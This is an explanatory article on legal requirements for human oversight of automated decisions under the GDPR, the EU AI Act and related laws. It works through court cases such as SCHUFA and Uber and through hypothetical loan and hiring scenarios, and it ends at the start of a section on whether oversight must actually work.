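# Legal mandates for human oversight and meaningful human control of AI

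## What is a human oversight mandate, and what is it meant to achieve?

A human oversight mandate is a legal rule that requires a person to be able to review, override or stop an automated system, or to make the final decision. Such rules apply in areas including credit, recruitment, welfare benefits, criminal justice and police use of facial recognition. The best known are European. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in uses the Act classifies as high-risk. Canada, Kenya, Brazil and Washington State also have such rules. Governments are separately debating whether to require "meaningful human control" of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

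There are separate questions about what an oversight rule requires, whether organisations comply with it, and whether compliance improves their decisions. A bank can comply fully and still refuse the wrong applicants, or it can improve its decisions in ways that no rule requires. The first step is to establish what the person is supposed to do and why the lawmaker wanted a person involved.

### A refused loan

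*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan in Germany. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that supplies businesses with information on people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA places a person in a group with similar characteristics, assumes she will behave as the others have, and computes a score, which is the probability that she will, for instance, repay a loan. OQ asked to see the data SCHUFA held on her and to have some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case to the CJEU, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases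 when the score is too low.

A law could require a loan officer to review OQ's file, including the score, and make the decision before a refusal goes out. It could require someone to monitor the scores while the system runs, with the power to halt it if, say, every applicant from one town suddenly began to fail. Or it could give OQ the right to have a person review her case again if she complains.

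Article 18 of the European Union's consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), provides for the appeal. A consumer can ask the lender to explain clearly how it assessed her creditworthiness, give her own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, whoever makes the final decision. A lender that rejects an application on the basis of such an assessment must also tell the applicant about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the outcome. Countries had until 20 November 2026 to start applying their national rules under the directive, though some may be late. In early October, the Spanish news report *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (Qué!, 2026) said Brussels was giving Spain two months to adapt its law.

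### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. For example, a judge may receive a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending but must still pass sentence. A human is on the loop when the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when an operator monitors a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), the source of both examples, compares the first arrangement to a gate, which the process cannot pass until someone opens it, and the second to a switch, which can go unused while the process continues.

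The two can look almost identical to the person at the screen. Suppose a system that used to wait for her approval now acts unless she vetoes within a minute. She sees the same case and perhaps the same two buttons, but if she is away from her desk, the old version does nothing and the new one goes ahead. An official who hears appeals fits neither category well, because the refusal has already taken effect and she reviews it only if the applicant asks.

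A person who must sign off on a decision is in the loop, even if signing off has become routine. Baum and Laux deny that merely clicking "approve" is oversight, and would reserve the word for a person on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene. Official usage is often looser. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight as any active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The looser sense is more practical for reading statutes, because some of them require a human signature on the final decision.

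Two more terms describe what the person does with the system's output. Overriding means departing from it, as when a loan officer lends to someone with a poor score. Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without examining them, as when the officer confirms forty refusals in a morning and opens none of the files.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, with too little checking. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes two forms. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she accepts a wrong AI reading of a mammogram despite contrary evidence in the image, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results.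 For example, a loan officer might see that a credit score was wrong about one customer, ignore the scores from then on, and make more bad loans as a result.

Rubber-stamping and automation bias often occur together, but they differ. Rubber-stamping is a behavior, and its cause may be as mundane as a quota or a full inbox. Automation bias can affect even a conscientious reviewer who believes she is checking. Some reviewers doubt the output and approve it anyway. The EDPS notes that an operator may hesitate to override a system because she fears the consequences if it later proves to have been right.

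### Three kinds of rule

Green examined what the rules require of the human overseer. He gathered 41 documents from around the world that mandate or advise human oversight of algorithms in government: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on disputed American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. He then sorted the documents by their central principle. He found them by searching recent legislation, academic articles, news stories and material from the tools' vendors and managers. His counts therefore describe only this collection, about a quarter of which concerns those American tools, and don't cover every such rule worldwide.

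Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Their model is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Kenya and South Africa also prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but attach protections. Twelve of these laws and bills expressly let the affected person ask for human intervention afterwards (Green counts these out of 19, not 20).

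A rule of this type requires little human involvement before a decision is made. Green argues that, read literally, the rule exempts any decision with even nominal human involvement. If nobody was involved, a person must review the case on request and consider changing the result.

The next group, of fourteen documents, insists on human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions in federal agencies is the clearest example. It says that where the likely impact is high or very high, "the final decision must be made by a human". All ten American documents are in this group. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score, advised staff to override the computed risk when their professional judgment called for it. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges remained free to decide how much weight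 to give them. Under these documents, the person must take responsibility for the decision and treat the output as advice, but is largely left to decide how carefully to consider it.

The remaining seven documents require human input to be "meaningful", a word their drafters chose because they had seen how easily human involvement becomes a formality. A Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition. Two of the seven are guidance on the GDPR, and in one of them the UK's data protection regulator warns that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. Article 22 can therefore require very little if read literally, but regulators interpret it as requiring a good deal more.

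None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. Green draws three requirements from them: the person must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it reaches its results, and routinely weigh all the relevant information without relying on the output.

OQ's loan shows how these demands differ. A clerk who passed on the refusal might satisfy the wording of a ban on "solely" automated decisions. Under a discretion rule, the clerk would have to be free to lend to her anyway. A requirement of meaningful input would be harder to meet, because the reviewer would need to understand the score, and SCHUFA treated its factors and weights as secret. The CJEU remarked that a lender in this position generally does not have that information, so a loan officer could have read OQ's whole file without learning why her score was low.

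More recent guidance has tried to supply the missing definition. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a symbolic gesture. That is a sensible aim but an awkward definition, because oversight that fails to improve decisions cannot count as meaningful. Green's three components are easier to test, because one can check whether a reviewer had authority, understanding and the relevant information, and then check separately whether her decisions were better.

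### What the person is there for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely specify what they want that person to do. It lists nine roles a lawmaker might have in mind, including some unexpected ones, such as slowing the process down or preserving jobs. Five purposes matter most for understanding the mandates.

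The most obvious purpose of a human oversight mandate is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds if it got no reply. No human was involved at any stage. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these fully automated findings to be wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different from the start, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

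A related aim is to prevent discrimination, since a system that is accurate on its own data can still reproduce a bias that society rejects. The preamble to the GDPR mentions discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion and health. These effects appear only across many files, so a law that requires a loan officer to review each file still leaves her badly placed to notice them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer might follow the results over weeks and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might order the retraining. Checks on fairness between groups belong mostly to the slower work on aggregate results.

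Lawmakers also want decisions to respect the individual case. A credit score treats OQ as a member of a group, but she may differ from the group in some way that matters. Crootof and colleagues give the example of medical software that estimates the risk of a treatment and may assume that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is usually reasonable, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust for this, even though the software hasn't malfunctioned. Oversight can also serve a person's dignity. For some of the automated decisions it permits, Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right to express her point of view and contest the result, and she may value that hearing even if the result stays the same.

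Oversight mandates are also meant to keep someone answerable. In OQ's case, SCHUFA said the lender had made the decision, but the lender would normally have been unable to explain the score. A named decision-maker gives an applicant or a court somebody to question. That person may not deserve the blame when things go wrong, however, and Green argues that oversight rules can do harm by letting vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

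A person responsible for stopping the system must be able to recognise that the whole system has gone wrong, and must have the power and the time to halt it. She does not need to judge any single case well. Sometimes nobody can step in fast enough. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car braking in an emergency, where human influence is limited to adjusting the settings in advance.

One rule can serve some of these purposes and fail the others. Suppose a bank gives every refused applicant half an hour with an officer who listens, explains the refusal and then always confirms it. The applicants get a hearing and a named person to complain about, but the officer never corrects a wrong score. A different officer might reduce the bank's error rate but increase discrimination by giving the benefit of the doubt mainly to people like herself. A stop button in the control room would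 not help an individual applicant in either case. Some purposes even conflict with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator may want a person in the loop for the sake of other values, regardless of the system's performance or even at its expense.

No one can therefore say whether an oversight mandate works until someone states its purpose, and each purpose calls for different evidence. An experiment that measures only accuracy, for example, cannot show whether OQ got a fair hearing. To test error-catching, one would compare the mistakes the system makes alone with those the system and reviewer make together. Comparing outcomes by group would reveal discrimination. To learn whether anyone is answerable, one could ask a refused applicant to find out who decided and why. To test the power to stop a system, an organisation can run a drill and time how long its staff take to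 notice a fault and shut the system down.

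## When does data protection law entitle a person to human review?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human review of a decision only if the decision was solely automated. Someone who wants a review must therefore argue that no person really considered her case the first time, and companies usually reply that somebody did. Much of the guidance and litigation concerns whether a person was really involved.

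### From the trigger to the safeguards

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on her or "similarly significantly affects" her. In OQ's case, the CJEU held that this right applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

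A decision has a legal effect if, for example, it cancels a contract or denies someone a welfare benefit. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" is vaguer. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The main European guidance is the *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection regulators that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced. Under the guidelines, the criteria are whether the decision could seriously change a person's circumstances or choices, affect her for a long time, or lead to her exclusion or to discrimination against her. Most targeted advertising does not have such an effect.

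The CJEU read the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions in Article 22 GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's overview, connects the prohibition with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law might authorise.

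The contract exception is contested because the text leaves unclear whether the decision or its automation must be necessary. A lender, for example, must make a decision before it lends, but it rarely has to automate that decision. The Working Party took the strict view that the automation must be necessary, and that it isn't if an effective and less intrusive method exists. It suggested that the exception might cover an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically sift them by hand.

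A further limit applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It needs suitable safeguards in either case.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must give the person at least human intervention, a chance to express her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include these same three safeguards. The Working Party expects the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the result, and to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the person has added. Under the GDPR's general rules, the organisation normally has a month to tell her what it has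 done about her request.

Somewhat oddly, Article 22 offers human review only for decisions that no human made. If an employee took a real part in the original decision and got it wrong, the article does not entitle the applicant to have another person review it.

Police and prosecutors come under a separate law, the *Law Enforcement Directive* (2016). Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Consent and contract are not exceptions, which is reasonable because a suspect has little power to bargain with the police. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. The restriction on decisions still covers only those that are solely automated. If facial recognition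 software flags a passer-by and an officer compares the images and decides whether to stop him, Article 11 probably does not apply.

### What counts as human involvement

The Working Party interpreted "solely" in Article 22 to cover decisions in which human involvement is only nominal. An organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", so the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Working Party's guidelines also say that organisations should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data.

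The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the same position in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and not apply the recommendation routinely. The guidance also says organisations should monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and the organisation cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, the ICO may regard the decisions as solely automated.

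The "why" in that advice is important because an agreement rate of 99% could mean that the reviewers are not paying attention or that the system is nearly always right. A regulator cannot tell which from the rate alone, but can from notes on individual cases, at least if the reviewers wrote them before they knew anyone would check.

Uber drivers tested this reading in the Dutch courts. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged signs of fraud. It said its risk team had investigated the cases, and two employees had to agree before it closed an account permanently. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this and found no solely automated decision. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not adequately shown what its employees contributed or what qualifications they had, that no employee had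 discussed the accusations with the drivers in person, and that the human intervention was little more than a symbolic act. Because the drivers had lost their access to work, the effect was serious enough to meet the legal test. The court ordered Uber to give them information about how it had made the decisions.

On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. It applied Article 22 to Ola's automated profiling of drivers, including scores for the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

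Uber described a procedure in which two reviewers had to agree, which is more than many organisations have. The company lost because it could not prove that the procedure worked as described. A driver could not have proved the opposite, because Uber held all the evidence.

The EU has since given such workers firmer rights in the Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*), which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. It covers people who work through digital platforms, whether employed or self-employed, and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems, and give them training and the authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority.

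A worker can also demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system has "taken or supported", and a contact person with whom to discuss it. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. Because the directive covers decisions that a system only supported, a driver is entitled to an explanation and a review even if employees examined his case carefully. The Uber drivers had to establish that the risk team's work was symbolic before they could rely on Article 22.

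### When a score counts as the decision

In the Uber case, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company, but in OQ's case, SCHUFA produced the score and a separate lender refused the loan. The data protection regulator for the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

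The CJEU held that a credit agency makes a solely automated decision when it computes a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to contract with someone. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so the court considered the term broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA, the credit agency, produced the score automatically. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low.

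The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's act counted as the decision, agencies could call scoring mere preparation and would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank would be unable to give one.

This made the legality of SCHUFA's scoring uncertain, because the agency now needed an exception to the prohibition in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court could identify only one possible exception, a German statute on scoring. It had serious doubts about the statute, partly because the statute regulates how companies use scores but not how they produce them. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the statute provided a valid exception, but added that if it did not, SCHUFA would be breaching Article 22.

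The ruling does not make every credit score a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that whether the score was a decision was the difficult part of the case, and that the CJEU resolved it by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Other lenders might behave differently, so someone would have to establish how they use scores before applying the ruling to them.

In a hypothetical case, Ana applies to a bank for a €5,000 loan. A credit agency gives her a score of 43 out of 100, and the bank treats any score under 50 as poor. Last year, 1,000 applicants scored below 50.

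Suppose first that the bank refused 990 of them. Its clerk sees Ana's score next to a red flag and clicks "confirm", as she does with all the others. Because the bank draws strongly on the score, the agency has made a solely automated decision about Ana, which must fit one of the exceptions. Under the 2018 guidelines, the bank has also made a solely automated decision, because its clerk had no actual influence on the result. If the bank relies on the contract exception or on consent, Ana can ask it for human intervention, and the person who responds must be able to lend to her.

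Now suppose that the clerk has Ana's payslips and rent agreement, and that the bank lets her lend to people with poor scores, as she and her colleagues did for 400 of the 1,000. She turns Ana down because the rent takes up more than half of her income. A human made that decision, taking the score into account, so Article 22 gives Ana no right to have anyone reconsider it. Article 22 probably doesn't cover the agency's score either, although the CJEU did not define "strongly", and a 60% refusal rate leaves room for argument. Ana would have to rely on other law, such as the right to a review under the EU's consumer credit directive.

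In a harder case between these two, the clerk reads every file with care and is free to lend, but she and her colleagues still refuse 970 of the 1,000. The bank has a good argument that its refusal is a human decision. The agency's position is much weaker, because the CJEU inferred the score's influence from what happens to low scorers in general, and these figures are close to "almost all cases". Ana might then have a claim against the agency but not the bank. That claim would be of limited use to her, because a reviewer at the agency could correct an error in her data and raise her score but could not make the bank lend.

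If Ana had scored 80 and the clerk had refused her because she was about to lose her job, the score would not have determined the refusal, so she would have little basis for complaining of an automated decision.

### The right to an explanation

A right to contest a decision is of little use to people who cannot find out why it went against them. The GDPR therefore also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The CJEU explained what this requires in a 2025 case from Austria about a very small contract.

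A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, adds that her credit score was good. In a final ruling, an Austrian court held that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic, or at least to explain properly why it could not. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the enforcement court did not know what the agency had to disclose.

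According to the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Ana might learn, for example, that she would have scored 55 if the agency had not recorded an unpaid phone bill from 2023. If she did pay that bill, she can tell the reviewer that the record is wrong.

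After the Austrian case, an agency can still claim trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did against OQ, but it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law that denies access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake is incompatible with the GDPR.

The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the system's logic "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22, so a company that has a person really review the system's output may avoid both the duty to explain the logic and the duty to offer human review. Critics say this gives companies a reason to appoint reviewers in name only.

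### Britain's new test

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a standard that used to exist only in guidance. Under the amended text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone assessing human involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Parliament specified no other factor, and the Act does not say how much weight this one carries. The natural reading is that the more a profile determined the outcome, the harder it is to call the human's part meaningful. That would count against the clerk who clicked "confirm" on Ana's refusal, and might count somewhat against her careful colleague.

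Parliament did not define "meaningful" any further, but it allowed ministers to make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to rule that rubber-stamping does not count, or that a brief check is enough.

The bigger change is that, for most personal data, organisations no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent to automate a decision. A British lender can refuse Ana automatically on nearly any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided that it tells her about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The right to human review remains, but the old restrictions on automated decisions now apply mainly to sensitive data.

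British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them, because the CJEU delivered it after Brexit. It is therefore an open question whether a British credit agency makes a decision when it computes a score.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change the EU's version as well, in a package of amendments to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only in the three permitted situations. It would also settle the argument about the contract exception by specifying that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

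LexBlog (2025) presented this change as a clarification of the existing exemptions. That description is defensible, because the CJEU already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, which is roughly what the new wording says. On the Working Party's strict view of necessity, a lender could seldom use the contract exception, because a bank can nearly always find somebody to read a file. Companies then have to rely on consent, which an applicant who needs the money will give anyway. Industry groups welcomed the change for this reason. Under the new wording, the person would still have the right to human intervention after the decision.

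EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argued that a looser necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. It also objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The objection about necessity is the stronger of the two. Every lender needs to make a credit decision before it lends, so if the contract exception applied even when a person could make that decision, it would cover most consumer lending. Ana's bank could then refuse her automatically, and a human would see her file only if she asked.

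The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have accepted part of each argument. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirms that the April draft kept both the prohibition and the wording of a right. But the draft also kept the Commission's view of necessity, moving it to the preamble. Under that view, an organisation assessing whether an automated decision is necessary for a contract need not show that only a machine could have made it. A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as an article does, so this would help lenders somewhat less than the Commission's version.

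The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the package. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that grades MEPs on their proposals, counts more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, after which the two institutions can start negotiating. The original Article 22, as the CJEU has interpreted it, applies until they agree on a text and it takes effect.

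## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it plays a safety role in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which is limited to solely automated decisions, Article 14 can apply even when a person makes every decision.

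The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, having an employee review a system's output before a decision is made does not qualify the system for this exemption if the employee cannot overturn the output in practice.

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and recommends which to reject, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Neither has to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and until August 2028 for products.

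### What the provider must build

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs. The first requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use, which means that thorough testing before release is not enough.

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both the system's intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as store managers using applicants' scores to set their pay. Under this paragraph, oversight matters most where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and testing.

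This is a narrower purpose than many scholars give to human oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that Article 14 does not mention protecting human autonomy, which the literature often uses to justify oversight. They argue that the article aims to counter discrimination, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right. Giving a rejected applicant a hearing for its own sake is harder to fit under the article.

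The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might stop the hiring tool from sending a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. Or the software company might instruct the chain to have a second recruiter reread every twentieth rejected application. Since either type is enough, a provider could in principle rely on instructions alone, provided they were adequate to the risk.

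The fourth paragraph is the most specific. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A recruiter might need to know that the software company trained the tool mainly on applications from full-time workers, and be able to notice if it began rejecting nearly everyone with a career break.
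- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 43 could be a 43% chance that the applicant will stay for a year, or it could mean that she ranks above 43% of the other applicants.
- They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
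- They must be able to intervene in its operation or stop it, with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state for the hiring tool might be one in which no pending rejection goes out. For a device that is keeping a patient alive, simply cutting the power would not be safe.

The item on automation bias concerns only awareness of the bias, and a recruiter can know about it and still accept every score. A warning on the login screen might satisfy the wording.

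### Two people for a face match

The last paragraph of Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras identified a visitor as someone on a banned list, two members of staff would each have to check the images before the guards turned him away. Separate checks are important because a second checker who merely endorses a colleague's verdict adds little.

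The two-person check has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It applies where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate, so a police force cannot decide this for itself. But a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so a country that uses the exception widely would remove the check where mistakes are among the most harmful.

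Article 26 provides a weaker safeguard when police use such systems to search recorded footage. They may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the system. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, this wording leaves unclear whether nominal human involvement is enough to comply.

### What the deployer must do

The software company can give the hiring tool an override button, but only the supermarket chain, as the deployer, can appoint somebody who is allowed to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

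The chain must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the tool operates. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend use. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that they are subject to the tool, and an employer that uses such a tool on its existing workers must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

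Article 26 otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources. It sets no minimum time for each case and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. "Necessary support" presumably includes enough time to do the job, but a chain that gave one recruiter 900 recommendations a day could still dispute what was necessary.

If financial services law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank fulfils the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This concession would matter to somebody in OQ's position. The bank must still meet the Act's duty to assign competent people.

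Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly puts its aims for human oversight into effect, and one of their reasons is this division between provider and deployer. They also criticise the lack of provisions on organisation-wide oversight and on how long oversight should last. In the case of the hiring tool, the software company knows how the tool works but does not see the recruiter's working day, while the chain sees it but largely depends on the company to say which measures are needed. If the company's instructions don't account for her workload, the chain could follow them fully and still have a recruiter who is too busy to notice anything.

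The 2026 amendment also softened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system have the necessary competence and training.

### One hiring tool under two laws

Baum and Laux compare Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR using their distinction between a gate and a switch. They call the person at the gate "constitutive" and the person at the switch "corrective". Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a person was part of the decision, whereas Article 14 depends on whether someone can effectively oversee the system.

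The supermarket chain could pass either test and fail the other. Say it receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs, and the tool recommends rejecting 900.

In one version, no rejection goes out until a recruiter approves it. She approves all 900 in three hours, or 12 seconds each, without opening any of the applications. This satisfies a literal reading of Article 22, because a human took part in every decision, but regulators would treat her part as nominal and the decisions as solely automated. Under the AI Act, the software company may have met its obligations if the tool gave her what she needed to understand, override and stop it. The chain would then probably be at fault for not giving her the time or authority to use those functions.

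Suppose instead that nobody approves the rejections, but the tool holds them until six in the evening. Each afternoon a trained analyst compares the rejected applicants with the others, reads a sample of 45 applications, and can halt the whole batch. One day she finds that the tool has rejected all 60 people with a career break, so she stops the emails and has the software company correct the fault. This is close to what Article 14 describes. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, however, the chain has still made solely automated decisions about nearly everyone, which is lawful only if one of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

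Baum and Laux argue that the second kind of oversight may protect people better than a perfunctory approval. That is convincing for the 60 people with career breaks, whose problem is visible only as a pattern, but less so for a single applicant whose work history the tool has misread. The analyst opens a random sample of 45 out of 900 applications, so that applicant's has a one in twenty chance of being opened.

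The timing of the analyst's check also matters. Because she acts before the emails go out, Baum and Laux would class her work as real-time oversight with a delay. If she instead reviewed the results at the end of each month, she could improve future decisions, but it would be too late to help the applicants already decided on.

In a third version, a recruiter reads every application and makes her own decisions, treating the score as one consideration. Article 22 does not apply, because a human made the decisions. But if the software company supplied the score without explaining what it means or where it tends to be wrong, the company may still be in breach of Article 14.

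The contrast between the two articles is useful but somewhat oversimplified. Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias in systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", so its drafters evidently expected some overseers to make the decisions too. The two-person check on face matches is also clearly a gate. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they warn that someone who operates a process may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or software that shows the operator where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark. The chain could follow the first suggestion by keeping both the careful recruiter and the analyst.

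The AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place, so the chain must comply with both laws. The main difference for the applicant is that Article 14 imposes duties on companies and does not entitle her to have anyone reconsider her application. Article 26 requires the chain to tell her that it used the tool, and she can complain to a regulator, but she has to rely on the GDPR or some other law for a human review of her case.

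### Does the oversight have to work?

Suppose the software company designed the tool well and the chain appointed trained recruiters with enough time and full authority to override it, but the recruiters still approve almost all of the tool's mistaken rejections. It is unclear whether anyone has broken the law, because the text supports two readings.

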